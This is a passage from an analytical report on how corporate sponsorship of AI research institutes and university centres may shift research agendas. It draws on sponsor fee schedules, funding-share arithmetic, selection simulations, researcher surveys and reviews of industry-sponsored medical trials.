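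The Vector Institute's public terms do not mention giving sponsors a vote on research. Vector owns everything created there, sponsors have no rights to it, and researchers are free to publish. Vector Institute's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launched in Toronto* (2017) gives the founding commitments as C$5 million for platinum sponsors, C$2.5 million for gold and C$500,000 for silver. Bronze sponsors paid C$20,000 a year. At those rates, the listed companies' contributions over ten years add up to about C$80 million, which matches the total that Vector announced for the decade. A platinum sponsor therefore paid roughly C$500,000 a year. If that price still holds, it is about 1.4% of Vector's 2024–25 revenue.

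Co-authorship is a closer form of contact than any contract term, and Mila reports that partners co-wrote a third of the more than 2,000 papers its researchers had published since 2018. Some of the partners are Mila's own startups, and co-authorship doesn't show whether the company or the professor proposed the topic.

| Program | Cheapest level with a say in topics | Form of influence |
|---|---|---|
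| Stanford AI Lab | US$250,000 plus extra money | Request a topic or professor; the director decides |
| Stanford Center for AI Safety | US$150,000 | Engage with one research theme |
| Stanford HAI | US$350,000 | Spend a wallet on research themes |
| MIT CSAIL | US$180,000 | Vote on one initiative's projects |
| NSF cooperative centres | Set by each centre | Vote on projects, with at most two votes |
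| Vector | No level published | None published |

### A safety centre whose members build what it studies

The Center for AI Safety is a useful test of how these terms might affect research on risk, because safety is its whole purpose. In February 2026 its core members were Accenture and Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, and NRI was an associate member. The center also lists Ford, Siemens, GE's research division and IBM as sponsors. Much of its research is on mathematical ways to check that vehicles, aircraft and neural networks behave as intended.

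At list prices the three members would pay about US$750,000 a year in total, with each core member supplying 40%. A single company therefore provides a far larger share of the center's fee income than any platinum sponsor does of Vector's budget. The center can also draw on public and charitable funders, including the National Science Foundation, the defence research agency DARPA, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. How worrying Torc's or Accenture's role is depends on how much of the budget these other funders cover, which the center doesn't publish.

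Torc has an interest in research that helps it show regulators its trucks are safe, and the center appeals to that interest by offering members "regulatory readiness". Torc's fees therefore probably increase the amount of safety research on testing and verification methods. Strategic members also help define flagship projects around what the center calls their most pressing safety challenges. A truck developer's most pressing challenge may be to pass certification, while the public may want to know how often trucks already on the road fail and who gets hurt. The published terms give the company a way to put forward its own safety question, but not the public's.

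Those terms also don't require members to hand over a product, its test data or its accident records. Stanford's openness policy makes such access harder to arrange. Under it, researchers shouldn't sign a confidentiality agreement with a member if a colleague without access to the secret data couldn't take full part in the work. The rule protects students and keeps research open, but it also limits how closely researchers in the program can study a member's private systems, where an independent safety evaluation would often be most valuable.

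An earlier version of the center's terms gave core members a seat on its board of advisors and a role in its leadership for the same US$300,000 a year. The 2026 benefits table drops both, which modestly reduces companies' formal power, although the prospectus still advertises "direct influence on research direction".

A defender of the center could argue that companies want its good name, which would soon lose value if it protected them. That argument is stronger for a suppressed result that later comes to light than for a study that nobody proposed. The current membership doesn't test it for chatbot research either, because none of the three members is a leading chatbot developer. One of the center's affiliated professors, the psychiatrist Nina Vasan, developed mental health safety benchmarks for language models. If a leading chatbot developer joined at US$300,000 a year, what happened to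 that work would be better evidence of the fee's influence than the contract.

### Requests, refusals and renewals

Two programs with identical terms can work very differently. The director of the AI Lab's program might grant every member's request or turn most of them down, and Stanford's rules don't require the program to publish the requests or the decisions. Some understandings are never written down. At the polymer centre, for example, private talks settled whether fees would replace companies' existing grants.

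Interviews could fill part of the gap, but the one published attempt at the AI Lab yielded little. Student reporters contacted 18 faculty members about the program for The Stanford Daily's *Inside the program that partners Stanford labs with private companies* (2019), and all of them were unaware of it, didn't reply or declined to comment. Professors who haven't heard of the program are unlikely to be adjusting their research to suit its members, but the reporters didn't say how many were unaware of it. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who co-directs HAI, had warned in a public talk that the line between industry-sponsored and academic research had blurred, and called for a consistent framework for such funding.

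The need to renew memberships puts pressure on institutes, whatever benefits they advertise. In 2019 the AI Lab expected members to commit for three years, but membership now renews each year when the fee arrives. HAI's affiliates must stay for at least one year, and the Center for AI Safety hopes for three. IUCRC (2017), a review by the program's evaluators, reports an average membership of 3.8 years at the cooperative centres. Large companies and government bodies tended to stay longer, while centres with higher fees tended to lose members sooner. At that average, a centre with 12 members must recruit about three new ones every year to stay the same size. Directors therefore have to keep the research attractive to prospective members as well as current ones. One way to measure the effect would be to compare the projects a centre starts shortly before its largest members decide on renewal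 with those it starts just afterwards. This would require project lists and renewal dates from the same centre.

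## Models of how funding changes a research agenda

Contracts and price lists show what companies may ask for, but not how far their requests could move an institute's research. For directed money, simple arithmetic gives an upper limit. Take one kind of work, such as studies of AI systems in use. Four numbers determine its share of the institute's budget:

- r is the members' share of the institute's revenue.
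- d is the directed part of the members' money.
- s is the share that the institute gives to this work when it chooses for itself.
- m is the share that members give to it when they choose.

Members direct a fraction r × d of all revenue, and the institute decides how to spend the rest. The work therefore receives r × d × m through the members' choices and (1 − r × d) × s through the institute's. Adding these amounts and rearranging gives:

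new share = s + r × d × (m − s)

If members provide 25% of an institute's revenue, as at Vector, and direct 40% of what they pay, as under Stanford HAI's 2022 offer, they direct 10% of its budget. If the institute would spend 12% of its money on risk research and members would spend 4%, the members' choices lower risk research's share of the budget by 0.8 percentage points, to 11.2% (0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 4%).

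Since r and d can't be negative, the direction of the change depends only on whether members want more or less of the work than the institute does. Members who gave it 20% of their directed money would raise its share to 12.8%. Larger payments only make the change bigger. Directed money can also add more to a small field than it can take away. The work's share would fall to 10.8% if members spent nothing on it and rise to 20.8% if they spent everything on it.

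Matched funding makes the effect larger. If each directed dollar commits a public dollar to the same project and total revenue stays fixed, members' choices govern 20% of the budget, so the shift doubles and the share falls to 10.4%. The table applies these figures to a hypothetical institute with C$9 million in discretionary funds and C$1 million in directed money from members.

| Case | Revenue (C$ million) | Governed by members' choices | Spent on the work | Share |
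|---|---|---|---|---|
| No directed money | 9 | 0 | 1.08 | 12.0% |
| Directed money, members want less of the work | 10 | 1 | 1.12 | 11.2% |
| Directed money, members want more of the work | 10 | 1 | 1.28 | 12.8% |
| Members want less, match comes from existing public money | 10 | 2 | 1.04 | 10.4% |
| Members want less, match is new public money | 11 | 2 | 1.16 | 10.5% |

Without matching, spending on risk research rises even where its share of the budget falls. When the match comes out of existing public money, spending on risk research falls below what it would have been without any directed money.

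The formula's weakness is that it holds s, the institute's own preference, constant. An institute that disliked the members' choices could cancel their effect by raising its own share from 12% to 12.9%. One that wanted to please its members might let its share slip to 11%, which would lower the total to 10.3%, a larger drop than all the directed money causes in the example. Most of the concern about membership is therefore that company money could change the institute's own choices, or the people who make them.

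### Selection without corruption

Companies can change a research agenda without pressuring anyone, by choosing which researchers to fund. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, start from the history of antiarrhythmic drugs, which suppress irregular heartbeats. In the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed about how to test them. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded researchers who used the quick method. When manufacturers convened a conference on how the US drug regulator should judge the drugs, they arranged for Morganroth, who had held his views before any company paid him, to chair it. When Winkle later found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled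 his contracts. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death.

Holman and Bruner then built a simulation to check whether selection alone could mislead a field. It has 20 scientists, who are comparing a drug with no treatment. Patients do well 50% of the time without the drug and 45% of the time with it. The simulation runs in rounds:

1. Each scientist tests whichever option she believes is better. At the start scientists differ in output, from 50 to 100 trials a round.
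2. Scientists measure success in different ways, so the drug looks better under some methods than others.
3. They share results with colleagues and update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.
4. A company gives extra trials to every scientist whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin, such as three percentage points.
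5. In some rounds a scientist leaves. The newcomer copies the method of an existing colleague, and the more trials a colleague runs, the likelier the newcomer is to copy her.

The company's money made the group of simulated scientists less likely to settle on the better option, and larger payments reduced the likelihood further. The money increased the number of results from methods favourable to the company and gave those methods more students. It could not have swayed the scientists' judgment, because they ignored who paid them. When all the scientists used the same method, the company had nobody to favour and the effect disappeared.

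This simulation concerns scientists' conclusions, but *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) points out that selection can also act on their research questions. If 20 professors each have an output of 75 units and four of them study harms from AI in use, the training rule gives a new researcher a 20% chance of learning that subject. If a company adds 20 units to the output of each of ten other professors, the chance falls to 17.6%, and if it adds 100 units to each, to 12%. The four have lost no money and nobody has changed topic, but s will drift down as the newcomers become professors.

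The company has to be able to choose whom it funds. It has little chance to choose when it pays a fee into a common pool, but it can choose with a wallet or an award paid straight to a professor.

In Holman and Bruner's model, the company also knows from the start which methods favour it, which no real funder does. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) removes that assumption. Its simulated company funds scientists, observes their results and becomes more likely to fund those whose results it likes. The company still disrupts agreement on the truth among 100 simulated scientists, and does so more easily when their methods are more varied. But it has to keep experimenting by making half its choices at random, because a company that commits early to a few promising scientists fails. A corporate member that renews every year and talks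 to many professors has a similar chance to learn whose results favour it, though most members join for recruits or training and may never look.

Public money doesn't necessarily correct the bias. Holman and Bruner added to their model a public agency that funded every scientist above a set level of output. Trials paid for by the company counted towards that level, so the agency also funded the scientists the company favoured, which made the group less accurate. When the agency ignored company-funded trials, accuracy improved significantly. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto object that a real agency would struggle to do this, because researchers' disclosures of company funding are unreliable. An institute faces a similar risk if a public grant or research chair goes to whoever already has the most papers and industry partners.

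Both simulations show that selection can distort a field of honest researchers, but they don't show that it has distorted AI research. They also include only one company with a clear interest, while an institute's members often want different things. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) describes what can happen when funders disagree. In the mid-twentieth century, the sugar industry paid for research on dietary fat and heart disease, while egg and dairy groups paid for research on sugar and heart disease. Each side was drawing attention away from its own product, but together they funded research on both fat and sugar.

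O'Connor and Freeborn also explain why accurate research can mislead a careful reader. Someone who is sneezing is more likely to have a cold, but learning that the pollen count is high makes a cold less likely, because pollen already explains the sneezing. In the same way, good evidence that careless users cause AI accidents can rationally make a reader less suspicious of the product's design. An institute could therefore spend more on risk research, and score well on the formula, while shifting that research towards causes no member is responsible for.

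### The freedom to choose questions

University professors can refuse a company's suggestion. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) treats that right as the defining feature of academic research. In its model, an idea must pass through several stages before it becomes a product, and at each stage a scientist can either do the practical work that moves it forward or pursue something more appealing. A university promises to let scientists choose, while a company makes them do the practical work and must pay them more for the loss of freedom.

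Let V be the value of the product, p the chance that practical work succeeds at the last stage, and α the chance that a scientist prefers the practical work anyway. Let R be the wage a scientist could earn elsewhere, and z the extra pay needed to make up for unwelcome work. With one scientist, the expected returns are:

- company: pV − R − (1 − α)z
- university: αpV − R

The difference is (1 − α)(pV − z), so the company does better when pV is greater than z. At earlier stages the payoff is only the value of reaching the next stage, which is smaller, so paying to control scientists is less worthwhile. Early research is therefore better done in universities and late research in companies. In one worked example with eight stages, a project has a 7.8% chance of success if universities keep the first three stages, and 4.4% if a company takes over after the first. The chance is lower in the second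 case because the company's scientists cost more, so it hires too few of them.

A scientist who is free to leave practical work may also start a new line of research, which a company that owned the original idea would close if it was too far from paying off. Aghion and colleagues measure value by products that can be sold, so they don't deal with critical work, but their reasoning extends to it easily. A study of the harm a technology causes in use leads to no product, so a company would rarely assign anyone to it, and it depends on researchers who choose it for themselves.

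Professors value their freedom to choose topics, which limits how much directed money can change their research. Aghion and colleagues cite Scott Stern's estimates that biologists accept salaries roughly 20–30% lower for jobs with more scientific freedom. A company would have to pay a committed critic heavily to change subject, but a professor who was nearly indifferent between two topics might switch for a small grant. Some of the money will also go to people who would have done the work anyway, so the formula overstates the funding's effect.

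The same model also gives a reason to welcome direction from members. Researchers left to themselves may prefer interesting puzzles to useful but more tedious work, such as checking an AI agent on thousands of routine tasks. A member that pays for such checks could get safety work done that professors would have neglected, since academic freedom protects critical work from companies but doesn't make professors want to do it.

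### Tests that no single company would fund

The best economic argument that membership moves research towards safety is that companies can share the cost of work none of them would fund alone. Suppose a set of tests for AI agents costs C$1 million and would save each of 20 companies C$100,000. No company would pay for the tests alone, although together they would save C$2 million. As members of an institute, they could each pay C$50,000. Aghion and colleagues trace the idea that companies spend too little on research when they can't keep its benefits to themselves to work by Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow around 1960.

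Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, model companies that must divide limited resources between developing a product and looking for its harms. When several companies race for one market, each spends less on harm research than a monopolist would, because that spending weakens its position in the race. If all the racing companies paid equally for a common test, none would fall behind the others.

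The case for pooling has two gaps. First, it is weaker in markets where luck largely decides who wins, because a company there loses less by diverting resources to harm research. In the model by Figueroa and colleagues, total harm research can then be higher under competition, since several companies are looking and one may find something. Second, if the institute publishes its tests, companies can use them without joining. Membership partly solves this free riding by bundling the tests with other benefits.

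If members gave such tests 30% of their directed money, the hypothetical institute would spend 13.8% of its budget on them, up from 12%. The gain could be larger if the tests attracted other funders. But the argument applies only to tests whose results most members want.

### Findings that create liability

The opposite argument is that companies avoid learning about harm because the knowledge can be used against them. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) made this argument about chemical manufacturers. American courts generally required people who fell ill to produce scientific evidence that a product had caused their illness. Victims and government programs rarely did this research, so a manufacturer could usually avoid liability by doing none, while testing for long-term harm risked producing evidence for lawsuits against it. Wagner reported that no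 toxicity research was available for more than 80% of chemicals in commerce, and partly blamed these rules.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) note that requiring companies to disclose what they know about risks reduces their incentive to look for them, and that a strong enough effect would leave companies with little to disclose. Figueroa and colleagues find that fines can also discourage investigation. If regulators allow products whose harm is unknown, a company that finds evidence of harm gains nothing and is fined. If regulators ban such products and impose the largest possible fines for known harm, a company that proves the harm can keep selling the product but earns nothing from it. In both cases, the company has no reason to investigate.

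Technology companies may already behave like this. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* recounts allegations by four Meta employees that company lawyers advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data on children using virtual reality headsets, to avoid trouble with regulators. The employees also said Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy.

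An institute complicates the argument, because the member doesn't do the research. Independent findings might help a bank reject an unsafe supplier, but a published study of the bank's own lending system could become evidence in a lawsuit against it. Liability gives members a reason to prefer supporting general benchmarks and tests of other companies' products over studies of their own systems in use. Legal risk, rather than hostility to criticism, would then partly explain the difference between safety research and critical work.

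The law could also encourage companies to investigate harms. Figueroa and colleagues find that companies may investigate early if regulators are likely to ban products of unknown harm and fines are moderate, since evidence that the harm is limited can prevent a needless ban. Their results mainly concern products that are hard to change after a harm is discovered. AI developers can often correct a fault, as MedMe did with its pharmacy voice agent, so they have more reason to look for one. A harm that comes from the business model, such as unfair pricing, costs more to correct, and the argument from liability still fully applies to it.

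### Banning matched funding and taxing company grants

Kirkham (2022), in *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science*, proposes banning matched funding and putting a heavy charge on company grants, with the proceeds going to other academics for research unconnected with industry. Kirkham gives the example of a small Facebook grant that a department tops up into a full PhD scholarship. In the formula, if a department adds three dollars from a fixed budget to each directed dollar, the shift quadruples and the invented institute's share falls from 12% to 8.8%.

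If the institute charged just over 8% on its members' directed money and spent all the proceeds on the neglected work, that work's share would return to 12%. A 40% charge would raise it to 15%. Both figures depend on that use of the proceeds, but Kirkham would send them to areas that industry is less likely to fund, which include much besides research on risk.

They also depend on companies continuing to pay. If a 40% charge drove away half the invented institute's members, along with their unrestricted fees, the institute would still spend C$1.2 million on the neglected work, up from C$1.12 million before the charge. If every member left, the work's share would return to 12%, but spending on it would fall to C$0.9 million. A ban on matching carries a similar risk where a public grant depends on company money.

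Kirkham also wants universities to stop counting company grants as a sign of good performance, and wants companies to fund organisations rather than named researchers. Both proposals address selection, which a charge on grants alone would leave in place.

Lotteries are another remedy for selection. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto found that when a second funder chose scientists at random, the company had more difficulty misleading their simulated field, though it sometimes still succeeded. The lotteries they have in mind would include only proposals that had passed a quality check. Northeastern Global News reports that O'Connor and Freeborn's paper suggests allocating industry's own research money by lottery. That would stop a company from picking its favourite professors, but the gap between m and s would remain if the company still set the lottery's subject.

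## Surveys of researchers and research centres

Surveys of researchers and centre directors provide evidence on whether company money has changed research agendas, as the models suggest it could. The largest cover American research centres and life scientists, mostly in the 1980s and 1990s. None of them sampled a membership-funded AI institute, so their findings apply to such institutes only by analogy.

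### What centre directors reported

In the early 1990s Wesley Cohen, Richard Florida and Richard Goe, working at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to find and survey every university research centre in the United States that took company money. A centre qualified if its 1990 budget was at least US$100,000 and any of it came from industry. They estimated that 1,056 such centres existed, and directors of 511, at 160 universities, returned usable questionnaires. They reported the results to the Ford Foundation in *University-industry research centers in the United States* (1994). Cohen, Florida and Randazzese analysed the answers at greater length in *For Knowledge and Profit* (1996).

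Like today's AI institutes, most of these centres combined public and company money. Governments supported 86% of them, and the median centre had six participating companies. More than three-quarters reported that the main push to set them up came from university staff rather than companies.

Nearly two-thirds of the directors (64.5%) said that companies had a moderate or strong influence over their centre's research agenda. Just over half (52.5%) said that participating companies could delay publication, and more than a third said that companies could have information deleted from papers before submission. Half of the centres that got most of their money from industry allowed such deletions, compared with 30% of the others.

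These figures record what companies could do, not how often they did it. The information a company could delete might have been its own confidential data rather than a research finding. The question about the agenda also didn't cover the direction of the influence, so a director who had added safety tests because members wanted them would have given the same answer as one who had dropped a study that was awkward for members.

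Cohen and colleagues interviewed research managers at a small number of firms, who described the centres quite differently. Many complained that centres had so many members that no single company could do much to shape the agenda, and that projects had to be general enough to appeal to everyone. Most preferred modest grants to a single professor or team. Both accounts can be true, since companies may have a strong influence as a group even if each has very little alone. But directors also had a reason to stress how closely they listened to industry, because some government programs required matching funds from companies.

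The survey also gives some reason to think that a strong institute can refuse its members' demands. Higher-ranked centres were less likely to let companies delete information, yet companies still concentrated their money on the highest-ranked centres, whatever those centres' rules on deletion and patents. These findings fit the current terms at Vector and Stanford, which give members no power to block a paper. A less prestigious institute with fewer other funders would probably find it harder to refuse.

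About 45% of the centres also reported that company ties gave them access to industrial facilities and data, which deployment-stage research on AI often lacks.

### Topics and secrets in the life sciences

Researchers are better placed than centre directors to describe their own choices. Blumenthal, Gluck and colleagues surveyed more than 1,200 faculty members at 40 American universities for *University-industry research relationships in biotechnology* (1986). Biotechnology researchers with company money were much more likely than those without it to say that commercial considerations had influenced their choice of projects and that their work had produced trade secrets. They also published, patented and earned more.

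In a larger survey in 1994–95, Blumenthal, Campbell and Causino sent questionnaires to life scientists at the 50 universities that received the most funding from the US National Institutes of Health, and 2,052 replied, a response rate of 65%. Companies supported the research of 28% of respondents. *Managing the Triple Helix in the Life Sciences*, an article by members of the survey team in *Issues in Science and Technology*, adds figures on papers and patents.

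| Life scientists, 1994–95 | With company funding | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Considered commercial value when choosing topics | 35% | 14% |
| Work had led to trade secrets | 14.5% | 4.7% |
| Had applied for a patent | 42% | 24% |
| Peer-reviewed articles in three years | 14.6 | 10.1 |

The gap in the first row is the closest any of these surveys comes to measuring an agenda effect. Even if company funding caused the entire gap of 21 percentage points, only 28% of researchers had such funding, so it would have led only about 6% of all the researchers to consider commercial value when they otherwise wouldn't have. The true effect is probably smaller, because researchers who already liked commercial problems were more likely to seek company money. A researcher might also consider commercial value and still choose the same topic.

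### Delays and unwelcome results

Blumenthal (1997) reported on secrecy among 2,167 life scientists at the same group of universities, probably including many of the same people. About 20% had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. Their reasons included filing a patent, protecting a scientific lead and slowing the spread of undesired results. About 9% had refused to share results with other university scientists.

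Delay was linked to company funding, but far more strongly to researchers' own commercial activity. After allowing for other factors, the odds of a delay were 1.34 times as high for researchers with an industry research relationship and 3.15 times as high for those who were commercialising their work. For a researcher who would otherwise have had an 18% chance of reporting a delay, those ratios imply chances of about 23% and 41%. This suggests that professors' own startups deserve at least as much attention as corporate sponsorship.

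Of the reasons for delaying publication, only the wish to hold back undesired results has much bearing on research on risk. In *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA* (Kneller, Mongeon and colleagues, 2014), 28% of the researchers who had delayed a paper gave this reason, or roughly 5% of all respondents. The survey team meant the category to cover both delays that a sponsor imposed and researchers' own decisions to withhold results. In a follow-up survey of American life scientists in 2006, 5% of those with industry funding reported a delay of this kind, compared with 1% of those without.

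Company-funded researchers were five times as likely as those without company funding to report delaying unwelcome results, the behaviour that matters most for critical work, but 95% of them reported no such delay. Some results may also have been unwelcome for reasons unrelated to the funder. A scientist might hold back a finding because it contradicted her own theory, and the 1% rate among researchers without company funding suggests that some do.

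The type of collaboration also seems to matter. Kneller and colleagues analysed interviews held in 2008 with 90 companies in the four countries and found that disputes over the freedom to publish were common in collaborations with a narrow aim but rare in exploratory ones. Shared research funded by pooled membership fees is closer to the exploratory kind, while a project that a single member chooses and follows through the year is closer to the narrow kind. The interviews cover only companies that were working with universities, so they leave out collaborations that never started because the two sides couldn't agree.

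### Applied work and academic output

Gulbrandsen and Smeby (2005), in *Industry funding and university professors' research performance*, surveyed university professors in Norway, including those outside the life sciences. Professors with industry funding were more likely to describe their research as applied and reported more publications. This counts against a simple trade-off in which company money increases useful work but reduces academic output.

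In the 1994–95 American survey, researchers who got more than two-thirds of their support from industry were less productive than those who got less, and their articles were less influential than those of researchers with no company support. *What, Me Worry?*, a review of policy research on industry ties, describes a study in which researchers' productivity rose with the share of their projects that involved company collaboration, up to about 30–40%, and then fell.

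These findings are only indirect evidence about safety and critical work. A shift towards applied work could increase evaluation research without helping critical work, and a count of papers doesn't distinguish between the two.

Higher output also matters because, in the selection models, new researchers tend to copy productive colleagues. Suppose that ten of an institute's 20 professors have company funding and publish 14.6 papers each in three years, while the other ten, including four who study harms from AI in use, publish 10.1 each. If newcomers choose mentors in proportion to output, each has about a 16% chance of learning to study those harms, compared with 20% if all the professors published equally. The survey can't show whether company money raised output or went to people who were already productive, but newcomers would copy the productive professors in either case.

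In *Research grants, sources of ideas and the effects on academic research*, Hottenrott and Lawson (2013) asked research units in science and engineering at German universities where their ideas came from. The larger the share of a unit's budget that came from industry, the more likely large firms were to influence its agenda. Units with public grants relied more on conferences and scientific literature for ideas.

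Hottenrott and Lawson then followed the units' publications for seven years after the survey. Units that took ideas from large firms published less, and their papers were cited less often. Units that took ideas from small and medium-sized firms showed no such loss and patented more. This design is stronger than a questionnaire alone because it compares researchers' answers with a later record. It still can't rule out that units already moving away from academic publishing sought out large firms. Fewer citations also don't make research less useful to the public.

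### Early grants and later careers

Questionnaires usually cover the past few years, but funding at the start of a career can matter for decades. Mitchell and McCambridge (2021), in *The ‘snowball effect’*, interviewed seven alcohol researchers in Europe and North America who had taken money from the alcohol industry early in their careers, between about 1970 and 2010. These interviews were part of a larger set of 37.

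The researchers had mostly approached the industry themselves. Public money for new researchers was scarce, senior colleagues already had industry connections, and in several cases a doctoral supervisor made the introduction. The grants were often small and came mainly from research foundations funded by drinks companies. One researcher got a travel grant to present work at a conference, and another used a small award to develop an idea that a public funder later supported.

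All seven researchers said that the funders had not interfered after awarding the grant, but one grant tended to lead to others. Colleagues with the same funder proposed joint projects, and industry bodies offered further money without open competition. Five researchers accepted invitations to advise industry bodies, and five went to industry-funded events. One met a senior employee of an industry group while giving a talk, and their conversation led to a new part-funded study. One researcher said that without the first grant "my career would have looked very different".

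Researchers also said the money had damaged their reputations as attitudes to the alcohol industry hardened, and some stopped accepting its funding. But all seven later won grants from governments or charities, so the early money hadn't tied them to a single funder.

Interviews with seven people can show how such a chain forms, but not how common it is. The interviewees were also established researchers looking back over as much as 40 years, after the grants had become embarrassing. McCambridge had taken part in public debates about industry funding, and Mitchell conducted all the interviews, which reduced the risk that McCambridge's views would affect the answers.

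An AI institute's sponsors can also meet researchers early, through mentoring and career fairs, and these meetings could lead to further contacts in the same way. But most of these sponsors have a less obvious stake in the results than a drinks company does.

### Reciprocity and self-censorship

Funders can also affect research without interfering in it, through reciprocity and self-censorship. Reciprocity is the tendency to return a favour, often without noticing. A researcher who has had help from a company may come to find its problems more interesting or its explanations more convincing, and sincerely believe that the money made no difference. Self-censorship is more deliberate. The researcher drops, tones down or delays a project or finding because they expect a funder to dislike it.

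In the survey of 1994–95, 43% of life scientists had received a research gift from industry in the previous three years, such as biological materials, equipment, travel or money to spend as they wished. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that recipients knew companies expected something in return, including acknowledgement in publications. Researchers can report such expectations in a survey, but even if they answer honestly, they can't report favours they returned without realising it.

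Researchers can report self-censorship, though they may be reluctant to. Students also seem to feel pressure. Issues in Science and Technology reported that in a 1985 survey of 693 advanced trainees in the life sciences at six universities, 34% of those whose supervisors had industry support felt constrained in discussing their results with other scientists. That constraint could come from a confidentiality clause, a supervisor's instructions or a student's own guess about what a sponsor would want.

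Pooled fees should weaken both effects. A Vector researcher whose salary comes from a mix of public grants and dozens of companies' fees has no particular funder to feel grateful to, and may not know which companies are members. Personal contact with companies, as in Stanford HAI's yearly project cycle, restores the link to particular funders.

### People the surveys miss

A survey of current researchers misses people who left or never joined. Suppose five of an institute's 50 researchers study harms from AI in use, and all five leave because they can't find funding for the subject. If a surveyor then asks the remaining 45 whether a company has ever pressed them to change topic, all of them can truthfully say no, although the share of researchers working on those harms has fallen from 10% to zero.

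Comparisons between funded and unfunded researchers have a related weakness, because companies can stop funding researchers they come into conflict with. Drug companies cancelled the cardiologist Roger Winkle's contracts after he began more rigorous studies, so a survey the following year might have counted him as unfunded. The funded group would then have looked free of conflict partly because he was no longer in it.

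Non-response is a smaller problem, but not a trivial one. About a third of the life scientists didn't return the questionnaires, and those with something to hide had the most reason not to. Cohen and colleagues telephoned 73 of the centres that hadn't replied and found that they didn't differ significantly from the others in budget, number of projects or number of corporate funders. They didn't report comparing how much influence companies had.

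Published opinion cannot replace better surveys. McCambridge and Mialon (2018), in *Alcohol industry involvement in science*, reviewed 161 journal articles, letters and commentaries on the industry's role in alcohol research. Most of the attention to the subject came from researchers with serious concerns, but few of the publications tested whether those concerns were justified.

Surveyors could reach some of the people at AI institutes they would otherwise miss by contacting everyone who held a post there in the previous ten years, including those who have left. Surveyors could also ask which projects people considered and dropped, and why, since a researcher may remember abandoning a proposal without thinking of it as company influence.

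## Reviews of industry-funded medical research

Reviews of medical research compare the reported results of studies with different funders, so they do not depend on what researchers remember and are willing to admit, as surveys do. Most of these reviews measure funding's effect on results rather than on the choice of research questions, but they help show what kind of company involvement changes a result.

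### How often trials favour their sponsors

The standard source is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review from Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated it in 2017. They collected 75 papers that had each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funders. Sismondo (2021) reports in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* that these papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

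The team pooled 25 of the papers to measure efficacy, or whether a treatment worked. The risk ratio, which is the share of industry-sponsored studies with a favourable result divided by the share among the other studies, was 1.27 (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would, with a range of 59 to 69. The National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) states that sponsored studies were "about 30 times more likely" to report a significant benefit, which appears to be a slip for 30% more likely.

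| Industry-sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable efficacy results | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

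Lundh's team rated the evidence on efficacy as moderate in quality, the evidence on conclusions as low, and the evidence on harms as very low. The confidence interval for harms is so wide that sponsored studies could be much more or much less likely than others to report that a product is safe. Another 19 papers measured how large a benefit the studies reported, but their methods differed too much for the team to combine the results.

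Lundh's team found no difference between industry-sponsored studies and others in how they assigned patients to treatments, kept track of those patients or chose which outcomes to report. The sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment, but their conclusions were less likely to match their own results.

### How a well-run trial can favour its sponsor

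*Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies* (Lima, Agarwal and Guyatt, 2024) attributes the good methods of industry-funded trials to money and scrutiny. Companies hire expensive contractors to monitor trials and know that regulators will inspect the work. The bias comes from choices that ordinary quality checks don't cover, such as which treatment the new drug is compared with. A company can test its drug against a placebo when an effective treatment already exists, or against a weak competing drug. It can also combine several outcomes into one, so that a drug that prevents hospital admissions but no deaths can appear to reduce "death or hospital admission".

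*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* (Akl and Khamis, 2019) cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials gave the control group a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug. Even an accurate trial of this kind can leave a doctor unable to choose between two companies' drugs.

Industry-funded trials may report positive results more often partly because of what they compare the treatment against. In *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*, 85% of industry-funded trials had a positive main result, compared with 67% of the others. This 18-point gap narrowed to 14 points among trials against an active treatment and 9 points among trials against a placebo or no treatment. Neither smaller gap was statistically significant, but only 37 trials had no industry funding, so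 the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials that tested the same antidepressants and antipsychotics against the same rivals under different funders, so the choice of rival could not explain differences in the results. Effexor, an antidepressant made by Wyeth, did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth funded, but in only one of the three with other funders. Across all the drugs, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial than when it was tested against the same rivals without that sponsorship.

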